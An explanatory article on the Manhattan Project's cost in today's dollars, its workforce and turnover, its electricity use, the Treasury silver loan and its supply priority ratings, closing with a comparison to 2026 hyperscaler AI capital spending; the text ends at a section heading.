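The project cost a little less than all the small arms on the list, about a third as much as all the tanks, and five times as much as the heavy field artillery. Those weapons went to millions of soldiers on several fronts. By the end of the war, the project had produced four atomic devices and the factories to make more.

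Wellerstein calls the B-29 the most expensive American project of the war, at $3 billion. That figure looks reasonable next to a rougher calculation he made elsewhere, in which 3,970 planes at about $640,000 each come to $2.5 billion before research and development. The Manhattan Project had cost about 60% as much as the B-29 program by August 1945, and a little over 70% as much by the end of 1946.

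The B-29 bomber cost more than the atomic bomb, but the bomb was probably the riskier purchase. An airplane that falls short of its design can still be useful, whereas nobody had shown that an atomic bomb would explode at all until the Trinity test in July 1945.

The weapons figures are less exact than they look in the table. They come from the part of the Army that handled supply, so they may leave out weapons the Navy bought for itself. They also depend on Brookings having applied one conversion factor to everything, which the close match between its total for the war and the Pentagon's suggests it did.

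Measured in the same prices, the United States spent about three times as much on tanks as on the bomb. Dividing Brookings's $64 billion for tanks by the familiar $2 billion for the bomb wrongly gives a ratio of 32, because the tank figure is in 1996 dollars and the bomb figure is in 1940s dollars.

### What would two billion dollars be today?

Wellerstein puts the wartime cost at around $30 billion to $50 billion in today's money, "depending on the conversion factors used". Berg and Ho's equivalent for the costliest year is $122 billion, which can exceed Wellerstein's figure for the whole project because the two measure different things.

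The table converts a round $2 billion from 1944 in four ways. The first three results are in 2024 dollars, and the last uses 2025 GDP.

| Conversion | Multiply by about | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP price index | 14 | $28 billion | What would the same amount of general output cost now? |
| Consumer prices | 18 | $36 billion | How much household spending would the money equal? |
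| Wages | 24 | $48 billion | What would the same hours of work cost now? |
| Share of GDP | 137 | $274 billion | What total would weigh as heavily on today's economy? |

**The GDP price index** covers everything the economy produces, including factories and machinery. It is GDP in current prices divided by GDP in constant prices for the same year. The index was 0.089 in 1944 and 1.254 in 2024, so prices rose about fourteenfold. It is the most suitable index for a project that bought a wide range of goods and services, from concrete to physicists' time.

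**Consumer prices** have risen more, to about eighteen times their 1944 level on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' index, which tracks what households buy, such as food, rent and clothing. Many online inflation calculators use this index, but it suits the Manhattan Project less well because Groves spent most of his money on industrial plants.

Adjusting for **wages** gives a higher figure because pay has risen faster than prices. In his 2013 article, Wellerstein used an index of production-line labor, reasoning that most of the work was construction. This turned $1.89 billion into $30 billion in 2012 dollars, a factor of about 16. Average hourly pay in the United States rose by about half between 2012 and 2024, which would bring the factor to about 24. This conversion estimates what it would cost to hire people for the same number of hours today. It is the roughest of the four because wages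 in different trades have grown at different rates.

These three methods explain most of the range from $30 billion to $50 billion. The rest comes from the choice of starting sum. The $1.89 billion spent to the end of 1945 becomes about $27 billion by the GDP price index, while the $2.19 billion spent to the end of 1946 becomes about $53 billion by wages. A figure in "today's dollars" may also be years old. Wellerstein's 2012 figure of $30 billion was based on wages, and it is close to a current price-based figure only because of another decade of inflation.

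Old conversions can also carry forward an odd choice of price index. The Congressional Research Service used the GDP price index to convert $2.2 billion into $22 billion in 2008 dollars, and the figures in *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2009, Historical Tables* confirm that the index rose tenfold from 1944. But they show that it rose only about 7.8 times between 1944 and 1996, whereas Brookings multiplied by 11.4. Brookings says only that it used 1944 as its base year. A special index for military spending doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the one in the same budget tables rose about eightfold.

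By the GDP price index, the $1.89 billion was worth about $14.7 billion in 1996 dollars, so Brookings's figure of $21.6 billion is nearly 50% higher. The difference doesn't affect Brookings's comparisons between weapons, as long as it converted all their costs the same way, but it does affect later updates of its total. Adjusting the $21.6 billion from 1996 to 2024 dollars by the GDP price index gives about $39 billion. Converting the original 1940s sum directly gives $27 billion, and is safer because it uses only one conversion from nominal dollars.

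**Share of GDP** measures how much the United States would have to spend now to devote the same fraction of its output to a project, rather than what the same goods would cost. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* puts GDP at $30.76 trillion in 2025, so the peak-year share of 0.42% would be about $129 billion. Rounding the share to 0.4% first gives $123 billion, close to Berg and Ho's figure.

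The $939 million that the project spent in 1944 comes to about $13 billion when adjusted only by the GDP price index. The same share of 2024 GDP is roughly ten times larger because a price index doesn't count growth in output. Between 1944 and 2024, prices rose about 14-fold and the quantity of goods and services about 9-fold, so GDP in current dollars grew about 130-fold. Adjusting by wages gives a figure in between, since wages rise with prices and some of the gains in productivity, but not just because the country has more workers.

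The same method gives a present-day equivalent for each year of the project:

| Year | Share of GDP | Same share of 2025 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 0.01% | $3 billion |
| 1943 | 0.17% | $52 billion |
| 1944 | 0.42% | $129 billion |
| 1945 | 0.27% | $82 billion |
| 1946 | 0.12% | $38 billion |
| **All five years** | | **$304 billion** |

The total is higher than the $274 billion in the earlier table mainly because it includes the full $2.19 billion instead of a round $2 billion. The right comparison for the total is the full cost of another program, and for the $129 billion it is a single year's cost. Spending at the August 1944 rate for a full year would be about $183 billion.

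Share of GDP is the best of the four measures for comparing how large an effort two societies made. The figure of $30 billion in today's money correctly adjusts the Manhattan Project's cost for inflation, but it badly understates what the United States gave up to build the bomb.

The share of GDP is a poor guide to what a contractor would charge for the same work today. Adjusting the original cost by the GDP price index or by wages would give a better estimate. By either measure, rebuilding Oak Ridge and Hanford exactly as they were would cost tens of billions of dollars.

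All four conversions start from what the Army bought in the 1940s, including processes that engineers have since replaced, so they don't give the cost of making a first atomic bomb with modern technology. A country enriching uranium today, for example, would have little reason to build another plant like K-25, because it could use centrifuges. The project had essentially given up on centrifuges by 1944, and Wellerstein notes that German and Austrian scientists working in the Soviet Union perfected them after the war.

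## How many people worked on it?

The number of people on the payrolls of the Manhattan Project's contractors peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. By the end of 1946, those contractors had made about 610,000 hires. Both figures come from the Manhattan District's history of its personnel. The number of hires is much higher because the contractors kept replacing workers who left.

### The count in June 1944

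Most of the workers were employees of companies or universities, not of the Army. Du Pont, for example, built and ran Hanford, and Tennessee Eastman, part of Kodak, ran Y-12 at Oak Ridge. The 125,310 figure covers these contractors' employees, with 84,547 in construction and 40,763 in operations and research. Wellerstein (2013) points out in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that the project grew to this size in 22 months, having been little more than talk and paper in 1942.

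In *White House Press Release on Hiroshima*, issued on the day of the bombing, Truman (1945) made public the figure of 125,000 for employment at the peak of construction. He added that more than 65,000 people were still operating the plants. His staff were evidently using the Army's numbers, since the District's table lists 65,984 people in operations and research for July 1945. He did not mention the 28,000 people still working on construction.

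Some sources give the rounder figure of 120,000, and Science News gives "more than 120,000". The main text of the personnel history also uses 120,000 for what it calls the peak employment period. The monthly total never fell below 119,700 from April to September 1944, so 120,000 is a fair description of those six months.

The figure of 130,000 probably adds soldiers and government staff to the contractors' total. It appears in Atomic Archive's *The Bomb Goes Public*, and Statista gives "almost 130,000" for June 1944, including military personnel. Soldiers could account for most of the gap between the two totals, since the District's enlisted strength peaked at 4,976 and the Army never authorized more than 699 officers for it. But the enlisted peak came in November 1945, so adding it to the contractors' total for June 1944 would mix two dates. The peak came that late partly because many of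 the soldiers at Los Alamos belonged to a different Army command until the end of October 1945.

Los Alamos makes little difference to any of these totals. The 125,310 probably includes the civilians there, because the employment chart in the personnel history has a line for "Santa Fe operations", meaning Los Alamos and related work, although the history's text excludes the laboratory. Wellerstein reads that line as a couple of thousand people at most. By November 1945 Los Alamos also had more than 2,200 soldiers, including 236 enlisted women.

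### Builders first, then operators

The District's monthly table starts in April 1944. These are some of the more telling months:

| Month | Construction | Operations and research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1944 | 87,732 | 33,907 | 121,639 |
| June 1944 | 84,547 | 40,763 | 125,310 |
| November 1944 | 51,937 | 59,289 | 111,226 |
| May 1945 | 34,815 | 68,928 | 103,743 |
| August 1945 | 25,903 | 62,490 | 88,393 |
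| December 1945 | 8,153 | 46,564 | 54,717 |
| December 1946 | 3,003 | 38,057 | 41,060 |

Two-thirds of the people on the project in June 1944 were construction workers. Their number had reached 90,000 in April, almost all of them at two sites. Oak Ridge peaked at 46,600 construction workers in April, and Hanford at around 44,000 in June. The National Park Service's *About Hanford* dates the peak of construction there to late 1944, with nearly 50,000 people living in the camp. That date is hard to believe, because by November the whole project, including Oak Ridge, had only about 52,000 construction workers.

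The number of workers in operations and research overtook the number in construction in November 1944 and peaked in May 1945. Oak Ridge needed many more operators than Hanford. Tennessee Eastman, which ran Y-12 at Oak Ridge, had 22,500 employees in August 1945, more than a third of all workers in operations and research. This helps to explain why Y-12 cost so much to run.

Contractors lost more than 14,000 workers in September 1945, the first full month of peace. The total fell to about 37,000 in October 1946, then rose slightly before the Atomic Energy Commission took over.

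The table combines operations with research, so it doesn't show how many workers were scientists, but they were certainly a small minority. Most of the workers were people any large industrial project would have needed, and the contractors recruited them in the usual ways. Building unions supplied most of the skilled craftsmen. Laborers came through the government's employment service, at first mainly from six southern states that still had workers to spare. Du Pont and Eastman transferred managers from their other plants.

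Scientists and technicians were scarcer, and many of those the project wanted were of draft age. In May 1943 the Army created a Special Engineer Detachment, which let it draft these men and assign them to the project, sometimes to the jobs they already had. By August 1945 the Army had selected more than 3,500 scientific and technical men this way. The Navy lent about 145 officers, mostly engineers for Y-12, because Tennessee Eastman couldn't find enough civilians.

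At Hanford, about 10% of the workers were women, mostly in clerical, food service and domestic jobs, and about 14% were African American men, mostly in low-skilled construction jobs. The National Park Service's *People of Hanford* reports that about 15,000 African Americans worked there and that they were segregated. These figures are consistent with a total of nearly 100,000 recruits over the life of the site. They cover all of those recruits, so the mix in any one month may have been different.

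### Why they left

The personnel history has detailed turnover figures for three groups of workers, but only for three months each. It gives each reason for leaving as a percentage of the workers who resigned.

| | Hanford construction, Apr–Jun 1944 | Oak Ridge construction, Feb–Apr 1944 | Y-12 operations, Jan–Mar 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average monthly turnover** | 20% | 17% | 6.6% |
| **Resignations per discharge** | 3 | 2 | 1.3 |
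| Own illness | 26 | 22 | 20 |
| Moving elsewhere | 19 | 25 | 31 |
| Another job | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Working conditions | 13 | 14 | 21 |
| Illness in the family | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Living conditions | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| Military service | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Wages | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| School | – | – | 2 |

A contractor that loses 20% of its workers a month has to hire the equivalent of its whole workforce every five months to stay the same size. For Hanford's 44,000 construction workers, that meant replacing almost 9,000 people a month. Hiring the equivalent of the whole workforce took about six months for construction at Oak Ridge and fifteen months for operations at Y-12.

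Hanford was a hard place to live. Robert Bubenzer, a production supervisor there, recalled heavy drinking and nervous breakdowns, and said "it was almost like being in prison." A quarter of the Hanford workers who resigned because of illness blamed the dust, so about as many people left because of dust as left for military service. Gosling writes that turnover dropped substantially after the summer of 1943, once the site had better pay, services and recreation. If turnover was still 20% the following spring, it must have been very high before.

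Secrecy made workers harder to keep, because managers couldn't tell them what they were working on or why it mattered. Security was also the reason for about one in seven of Tennessee Eastman's firings at Y-12, though absenteeism accounted for far more. In construction, absenteeism accounted for roughly three-quarters of firings at both sites.

Very few people gave wages as their reason for resigning, but pay probably mattered more than the table suggests. In August 1943 Du Pont cut the working week at Hanford from 58 hours to 48, against Groves's advice, and turnover rose sharply among electricians, steamfitters and other trades the project badly needed. After Groves ordered the company to raise the week to 54 hours, turnover fell and recruitment improved, apparently because longer hours meant bigger paychecks. Some of those who left for "another job" may have been looking for better pay.

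Among workers who resigned from Y-12, half of the women left because they were moving elsewhere, compared with 17% of the men. That category included moving to join a husband.

### From jobs to hires

Wellerstein read the figure of about 610,000 hires from a bar chart in the personnel history, which doesn't print the exact number. He read the matching bar for terminations, which covers everyone who resigned, lost their job or finished it, as more than 560,000. The two figures are consistent, since 610,000 hires minus the 41,060 people still at work in December 1946 leaves about 569,000 departures.

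That is nearly five hires for every job at the peak. The 610,000 figure counts hires, not different people, so anyone hired twice counts twice. This must have happened often. The District ran exit interview offices that tried to persuade people who were quitting to take another job on the same site. When a contractor cut its workforce, these offices steered the surplus workers to other contractors. Many builders also stayed on to operate or maintain the plants they had finished. A move between contractors probably counted as a termination and a new hire, so one person could account for two or three hires without leaving Oak Ridge.

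Nobody seems to have worked out how many hires were repeats. If one in five were, the 610,000 hires would represent at most 488,000 people. The National Park Service says that over 500,000 people contributed to the project, which counts each hire as a different person. Its figure may still be about right, because the chart leaves out soldiers and government employees, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the peak of 125,310.

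### How many hires by August 1945?

Some of the 610,000 hires came after the war, so they had nothing to do with building the first bombs. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 came before the end of August 1945. His method has four steps:

1. Take the number of people employed in each month, reading the earlier months off the District's chart.
2. Assume that contractors replaced a fixed percentage of the workforce every month, in addition to any hiring for growth.
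3. Adjust that percentage until the hires add up to about 610,000 by December 1946. The best fit is about 17%.
4. Subtract the hires made after August 1945.

The monthly headcounts can be used to check the last step. From September 1945 to December 1946, they add up to about 759,000 worker-months (one worker-month is one person employed for one month). At a hiring rate of 17% a month, contractors would have made about 129,000 hires over that period, which leaves 481,000 before September 1945, within 1% of his estimate.

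One of his readers, John Maurer, objected to the uniform rate. He argued that wartime turnover must have been lower than the average for the whole period, because so many people left after the war. Wellerstein replied that turnover did vary a lot, reaching about 42% for construction at Oak Ridge in November 1945, but that his 17% is a replacement rate. This answers most of the objection, because contractors who were shutting down work had no reason to replace the people they let go.

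He was also somewhat reassured that 17% is close to the turnover rates at the two big construction sites, but it is a poor guide to the period after the war, when most of the builders had gone. Operations and research made up 88% of the worker-months after August 1945, and the only turnover figure for operations is 6.6%. Applying that rate to operations and research, and 17% to construction, gives only about 60,000 postwar hires. If the total was 610,000, the other 550,000 were hired during the war.

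This alternative also has weaknesses, since it extrapolates from three months of data at one plant to sixteen months of peace, when people had more reason to go home. Figures from Hanford show why such extrapolation is risky. According to the Manhattan District's history of construction there, recruiters interviewed 262,040 people and hired 94,307, or about two for every job at the peak. At a turnover of 20% a month, Hanford would have gone through that many recruits in less than a year, but construction lasted two years. Either the rate was much lower for long stretches, or Hanford took on many workers outside the recruiting program.

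Wellerstein's rounded estimate of about half a million is still reasonable for hires up to August 1945. The number of hires is more likely above 485,000 than below it, but the number of different people hired was probably smaller.

### What share of the country was that?

The US labor force was between 53 and 56 million during the war, according to the historical statistics that Wellerstein cites. Taking 55 million for the labor force and about 138 million for the population gives these shares:

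| Count | Number | Share of labor force | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak employment, June 1944 | 125,310 | 0.23% | 0.09% |
| Hires to August 1945 (Wellerstein's estimate) | 485,000 | 0.9% | 0.35% |
| Hires to December 1946 | 610,000 | 1.1% | 0.44% |

The first row is the one to compare with employment on other projects at a given moment. It supports Wellerstein's remark that the project employed nearly one in every thousand Americans at its peak.

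The other two rows are upper limits on the share of Americans who ever worked on the project, because they count every hire as a new person. They also compare several years of hiring with the labor force at one moment. Young people started work and older people retired between 1942 and 1946, so more than 55 million Americans were in the labor force at some point in that period. The evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than "up to about 1%".

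Wellerstein has also seen estimates that the Soviet Union used about 600,000 people to build its first bomb. That would be 0.35% of its population of around 170 million, the same share as his figure for the United States. Comparing the Soviet total with the American peak of 125,000 makes the Soviet effort look almost five times as large.

At its peak, the project's share of the labor force was about half its 0.42% share of GDP in 1944, partly because much of the money went to suppliers, whose workers are mostly missing from the headcount. Another of Wellerstein's readers, Dan Downing, suggested that one could argue for 10% of the American workforce if all the supporting labor were included.

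The project's budget was too small for it to have employed ten percent of the labor force, or about 5.5 million people. Divided equally among them, the $939 million it spent in 1944 would have given each person about $170. That is about six weeks' pay at 58 cents an hour, the lowest rate for laborers at Oak Ridge in 1945.

A similar calculation gives a rough ceiling on the number of jobs the project could have supported. If every dollar it spent in 1944 had eventually become wages, at $1 an hour for 2,400 hours a year, the money would have paid for about 390,000 full-time jobs, or 0.7% of the labor force. The real number was probably well below this, because some of the money went to profits, rents and taxes, and skilled workers earned more than $1 an hour.

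### Was it as big as the car industry?

The Manhattan Project's labor force appears to have been much smaller than the American automobile industry's, although Atomic Archive describes the project's plant, payroll and labor force as comparable in size to the industry's. Car and parts makers had roughly 400,000 production workers in 1939, and well over half a million during the war, when they made tanks, trucks and aircraft engines instead of cars. The project's peak workforce was less than a third of the prewar number and less than a quarter of the wartime one. By August 1945, when the public first heard of the project, it had 88,000 contractor employees left.

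The figures for the car industry are approximate, but they would have to be about three times too high for the project's workforce to have matched the industry's. The project does look as big as the car industry if we use its 485,000 or 610,000 hires as the size of its workforce. But a fair comparison would then also have to count everyone the car makers hired over the same years, and they too were hiring during the war, when there were more jobs than workers.

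## How much electricity, material and priority did it take?

In peacetime, competition for scarce goods raises their prices and so adds to a project's budget. During the war it often didn't, because the government controlled many prices and wages. A contractor who needed copper or a lathe could not simply outbid everyone else. Delivery depended on the contractor's place in a queue run by the War Production Board, the agency that controlled American industry from January 1942. Two programs could pay the same price for the same motor but wait very different times for it, and their accounts would not show the difference.

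The Manhattan Project's budget therefore understates what it took from the rest of the war effort. According to the Manhattan District's volume on priorities, suppliers shipped more than 55,000 carloads of materials and equipment to Tennessee alone, and the project had over 12,000 pieces of construction equipment in use at one time.

### Did Oak Ridge use a seventh of the country's electricity?

Oak Ridge used about 0.9% of US electricity in its busiest month, although many accounts say one-seventh, or 14%. The larger figure comes from the 1987 autobiography of Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the District under Groves. Gosling repeats it for the end of the war, and the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside* applies it to the whole period from 1943 to 1945.

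The physicist Cameron Reed checked the claim against wartime records in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*. Electricity consumption at Oak Ridge peaked in August 1945 at about 200 million kilowatt-hours for the month. The country generated an average of 272.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year from 1943 to 1945, or about 22.7 billion a month. Oak Ridge's peak consumption was therefore about 0.9% of average monthly generation.

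Using one-seventh of US electricity would have been physically impossible. That share comes to about 3,240 million kilowatt-hours a month, or a steady 4,400 megawatts. The transmission equipment at Oak Ridge could deliver only 310 megawatts, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency that supplied the site, had a total capacity of 2,507 megawatts in August 1945.

Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of Oak Ridge's share of the TVA's capacity. The site's 310 megawatts were about one-eighth of the TVA's 2,507. The guess fits even better with the electricity the TVA actually generated, since power plants rarely run at full capacity all month. Oak Ridge used an average of 269 megawatts in August 1945, which would be almost exactly one-seventh of the TVA's output if its plants were running at three-quarters of capacity. This is still a guess, and some of the site's electricity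 may not have come from the TVA, because K-25 had its own powerhouse.

Y-12 used most of the power. From November 1943 to July 1945 it consumed just over 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours, which Reed estimates was about 100 times the energy released by the Hiroshima bomb. This was about 0.3% of the electricity the country generated over those months.

Even the corrected figure is large for one site. In the summer of 1945 the whole project was spending at a rate of about 0.3% of GDP, so Oak Ridge's share of the nation's electricity was about three times the project's share of GDP. Hanford used additional electricity. In September 1944 the War Production Board ordered the Bonneville Power Administration, which sold power from federal dams in the Northwest, to serve Hanford before any other customer in an emergency, though no such emergency occurred.

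### Silver from the Treasury

Y-12's magnets needed huge coils of highly conductive metal, normally copper. The project had the money for copper, but taking that much would have seriously interfered with other war programs, especially artillery shell production. Silver conducts electricity even better, and the US Treasury had tens of thousands of tons in storage.

The District first estimated that it needed about 6,000 tons of silver. As Y-12 grew, the loan grew to about 14,700 tons, enough to make a cube 35 feet on each side, according to Inside Science. Reed's *Bullion to B-fields* dates the melting and casting of the bars to between October 1942 and September 1944. Contractors turned them into magnet coils and busbars, the heavy strips that carried current to the magnets.

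Sources disagree widely about what the silver was worth. The District's history says about $250 million, while Y-12's *Our Hidden Past* says $600 million. The likely explanation is that silver had two prices. Time's *mining silver in uniform*, a wartime news report, says that more than 40,000 tons of Treasury silver had cost the government about $675 million, which is roughly 58 cents an ounce. The official price was $1.29 an ounce, several times the price on the world market. The project's 14,700 tons come to about 429 million troy ounces:

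| Price per ounce | Value of the loan |
|---|---|
| 58 cents, what the Treasury had paid | $249 million |
| $1.29, the official price | $553 million |

The first result matches the District's figure, and the second is reasonably close to Y-12's. The lower result better reflects what the silver was worth, because the official price was artificial.

The silver was worth $250 million, about 13% of everything the project spent up to the end of 1945 and nearly as much as Y-12 cost to build. The accounts left out its value because it was a loan. Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025) quotes a passage from Groves's memoir that gives construction costs "exclusive of the value of silver borrowed from the Treasury". The accounts presumably include the cost of casting the silver into coils.

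Leaving the silver out of the project's cost is mostly reasonable, because all but 67 tons went back after the war. Y-12 kept the rest until 1970 to separate isotopes for medical research. A fairer charge would be something like rent. If the District had paid the Treasury 2.5% annual interest on $250 million for three years, the total would have been about $19 million, or 1% of the project's cost.

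The loan shows how little prices mattered. At the Treasury's cost, silver was worth about $8.50 a pound, while copper sold for about 12 cents. Nobody would normally build magnets from silver when it costs 70 times as much as copper. But the silver was sitting idle in vaults and the copper was needed for shells, so using silver took less from the war effort. A history from Berkeley Lab, where scientists developed the Y-12 process, calls this solution "possible only in wartime".

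It is less clear how unusual the loan was. The District's history says only a few other war plants had borrowed silver, in very small amounts. Time reported that the Aluminum Company of America needed at least 14,000 tons of silver, almost as much as Y-12. Time was describing a plan, so the company may have borrowed less than expected, or later. But the bomb project was clearly not the only one short of copper.

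### What the AAA rating allowed

Every important military order carried a priority rating, and manufacturers had to accept rated orders and schedule them by rating. AAA was the highest rating. The Manhattan Project also used AA-1, AA-2X and AA-3, in descending order of priority. It had the right to put AAA on particular orders, but the project as a whole never had AAA priority, although people sometimes say it did.

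| Date | Rating | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| July 1942 | AA-3 | The whole project |
| September 1942 | AAA | Individual items that could not otherwise arrive in time |
| February 1943 | AA-1 and AA-2X | Individual items |
| March 1943 | AA-2X | The whole project |
| July 1944 | AA-1 | The whole project |

AA-3 was the ordinary priority rating for war construction in 1942. It was too low for some of the project's orders, but it helped keep the project secret because a higher rating would have attracted attention. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had also reserved AA-1 and AA-2 for programs such as landing craft, aircraft, rubber and high-octane gasoline, and did not allow them for construction.

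Groves obtained the AAA authority on 26 September 1942. The War Production Board normally wanted a detailed justification for each AAA order, which the District could not give without revealing what it was building. So the Board let the District's liaison officer in Washington issue the ratings himself and report each one within 24 hours. According to the District's history, no other program had such an arrangement.

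For several months, this meant the District could use the top rating or a fairly low one, but nothing in between. Early in 1943 it wanted about $5 million of equipment from General Electric, and more than 80% of the orders at the plants involved were already rated AA-1. General Electric could not schedule the work with an AA-3 rating. Groves wrote that AA-1 would have been enough, but he had to use AAA for much of the order. He got permission to use AA-1 a few days later.

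The District issued AAA certificates for a little over $77 million of goods between October 1942 and March 1946. That is only about 4% of what the project had spent by August 1945, so the highest rating went to a small set of bottlenecks. Other programs used it even less. From October 1944 to February 1945, the AAA orders broke down like this:

| Program | AAA orders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan District | $9 million | 41% |
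| Rest of the Army | $5 million | 23% |
| Navy and all others | $8 million | 36% |

The project was taking about 1% of federal outlays at the time, so its 41% share of AAA orders was about forty times its share of the money. AAA was for emergencies, and most weapons were made under lower ratings, so the project's share of American war production was far below 41%. The project had an unusual number of emergencies because its engineers were still designing plants while contractors built them.

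### Who had to wait

A high priority rating did not always get an order filled. At Thordarson Electric in Chicago, which made transformers and other electrical parts, more than 100 of the project's orders were rated AAA by the spring of 1944. Each contractor told the company that its job was the most important in the war. Thordarson could no longer use the ratings to decide what to make first, so the District scheduled virtually the whole plant's production for about a year.

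The War Production Board could also issue a *directive*, an order telling a particular manufacturer what to make and when, regardless of priority ratings. According to the District's history, the project was the greatest single beneficiary of these orders in the war effort. Steel mills and foundries alone received about 1,200 directives for the project, of the highest class the Board issued for steel. Some directives were very small. One from January 1945 sent Oak Ridge a single industrial truck by giving it a paper company's place in the production schedule.

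Other directives moved workers as well as goods. In August 1944, when Allis-Chalmers was behind schedule on blowers for K-25, the Board had it transfer about 300 machinists from its main plant to the plant making the blowers. The project reserved about 95% of the alloy-steel machining capacity at the Duriron Company in Ohio, where its orders conflicted with work for high-octane gasoline, heavy ammunition and rayon tire cord.

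The project also faced competition from other war programs. In January 1944 Patterson complained to the head of the War Production Board that publicity for landing craft and high-octane gasoline had begun to slow the District's work, and he asked for a statement putting the project ahead of all other programs. By May 1945 the top category of the Board's urgency list contained only the project and certain aircraft carriers, and the project came first if the two conflicted.

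It is hard to say how much other programs lost. Patterson told the Board that the project's needs had not interfered seriously with them, but he said this while asking for a favor. The District's history stresses efforts to limit disruption, but admits that the Board and the Army's supply command constantly complained about the District's last-minute orders. Neither Patterson nor the history gives a count of tanks or landing craft delayed by the project.

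The District avoided some conflicts by buying secondhand. It acquired about 4,000 used machine tools as well as 5,000 new ones. When Los Alamos needed 70 tools early in 1944, manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. The Washington office found an aircraft factory on Long Island that was losing its contracts, and stationed an officer there to stop anyone else from removing the tools. Army trucks waited at the plant until the transfer went through, and Los Alamos got all 70. The District also took other tools from the plant for Oak Ridge. According to the history, the transferred tools were worth $600,000, a trivial sum for the project, and the time saved was far more important.

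### Electricians, toolmakers and scientists

Labor had its own priority system. Wage controls limited how far contractors could raise pay to attract workers. Anyone who left essential work without a certificate from their employer was, at least on paper, barred from a new job for 60 days. The War Manpower Commission, which ran this system, could release a worker to the Manhattan Project even if the employer objected.

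The project was also the first whose jobs were offered to job seekers before any others. According to the Manhattan District's personnel volume, this began in 1943, when Oak Ridge urgently needed about 300 laborers. The Commission later applied the system nationwide and in 1944 gave the project its Number 1 priority. Recruiting was still exhausting. A man who hired workers for Hanford across seven states recalls in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Phil Gardner’s Interview* that he traveled more than 100,000 miles to meet rising quotas.

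The worst shortages involved small numbers of people. At one point Hanford and Oak Ridge needed 2,500 more electricians, equal to less than 3% of the project's peak construction workforce. Ordinary recruiting failed, so Patterson, Groves and the president of the electricians' union arranged to borrow electricians from other employers for 90 days at a time. Late in 1944 Los Alamos needed 190 machinists and toolmakers. The District sent teams to six regions of the country, each with an Army officer, a recruiter and a security agent. The teams could take workers from other urgent war programs even if their employers objected, and they found the men within a month.

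Physicists and chemists were harder to replace. The project got many of them through research contracts with universities, which brought in scientists along with their laboratories. Berkeley's laboratory had sent 200 people to Oak Ridge by 1944. Chemical companies released some key staff when the District asked, and the Commission could overrule any company that refused. The District also sought draft deferments for young scientists and technicians, because losing them would have crippled its research.

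Money mattered more for scientists than for most other workers. According to the personnel history, staff at the universities and other research contractors probably received the largest raises on the project, partly to match the pay of scientists in industry. Many asked for more than the District thought justified, but it paid them anyway because it could not succeed without them.

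## How much is being spent on AI in 2026?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect their capital expenditure to total $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. That total includes some spending unrelated to AI and some on sites abroad, and it excludes other companies' AI investment. AI investment inside the United States is probably between 1.5% and 2% of GDP this year.

### What the companies report

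Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta are the largest *hyperscalers*, companies that run very large data centers. After all four had reported in October, Fitzgerald (2026) put their results side by side in *Follow the CAPEX*. The figures are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Spent, July–September 2026 | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
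|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 140 or more | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| **All four** | **210** | **640 or more** | **720–740** |

The third-quarter total was 84% higher than a year earlier. Wall Street analysts initially underestimated the increase. The Next Web (2026), using figures from Reuters, reports that their consensus forecast for the year rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

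Only Microsoft has recently lowered its spending forecast, by $5 billion, and not because demand was weak. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that other firms were late delivering computing capacity to Microsoft. Microsoft's finance chief said customers still wanted more than the company could supply.

Spending in 2026 could well exceed the forecasts. The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, with Alphabet and Meta spending $218 billion of that and Amazon and Microsoft about $297 billion. Amazon and Microsoft expect to spend $390 billion between them this year, which leaves about $93 billion for the last quarter. Microsoft plans to spend over $50 billion in that quarter, so Amazon would have to cut its spending from $79 billion in the third quarter to around $43 billion to meet its forecast. Differences in how Amazon's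 leases are counted explain only a little of that gap. If Amazon instead kept up its third-quarter pace, the four companies would spend about $755 billion this year, even with Alphabet and Meta at the bottom of their forecast ranges.

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly", but neither has given a number. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars for the four companies is likely. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimated $1.09 trillion for the same four plus Oracle, using each company's signed contracts, leases and revenue plans. The $285 billion estimate for Amazon, for example, is based partly on the computing capacity it has promised to the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

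Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* also shows about $1.1 trillion for 2027, but then spending stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Analysts apparently expect spending to level off but remain very high.

### Oracle and the smaller builders

Oracle, a software company that now rents out computing power on a large scale, spent $21 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. The Wachters put its 2026 forecast at $65 billion, which brings the total for the five companies to roughly $800 billion. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) gives a similar estimate of "more than $800 billion." The same five companies spent about $97 billion in 2020.

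Oracle's figure leaves out some of the equipment in its data centers, because some customers pay for chips in advance or bring their own.

The Wachters also looked at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and four specialist firms that own data centers and rent out the chips inside them: CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda. These five added about $38 billion in capital expenditure in 2025, more than double the year before. Hyperscalers record payments for capacity rented from the specialists as running costs, so adding the two groups' capital expenditure together does not count the same money twice.

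### Why this isn't "AI spending in the United States"

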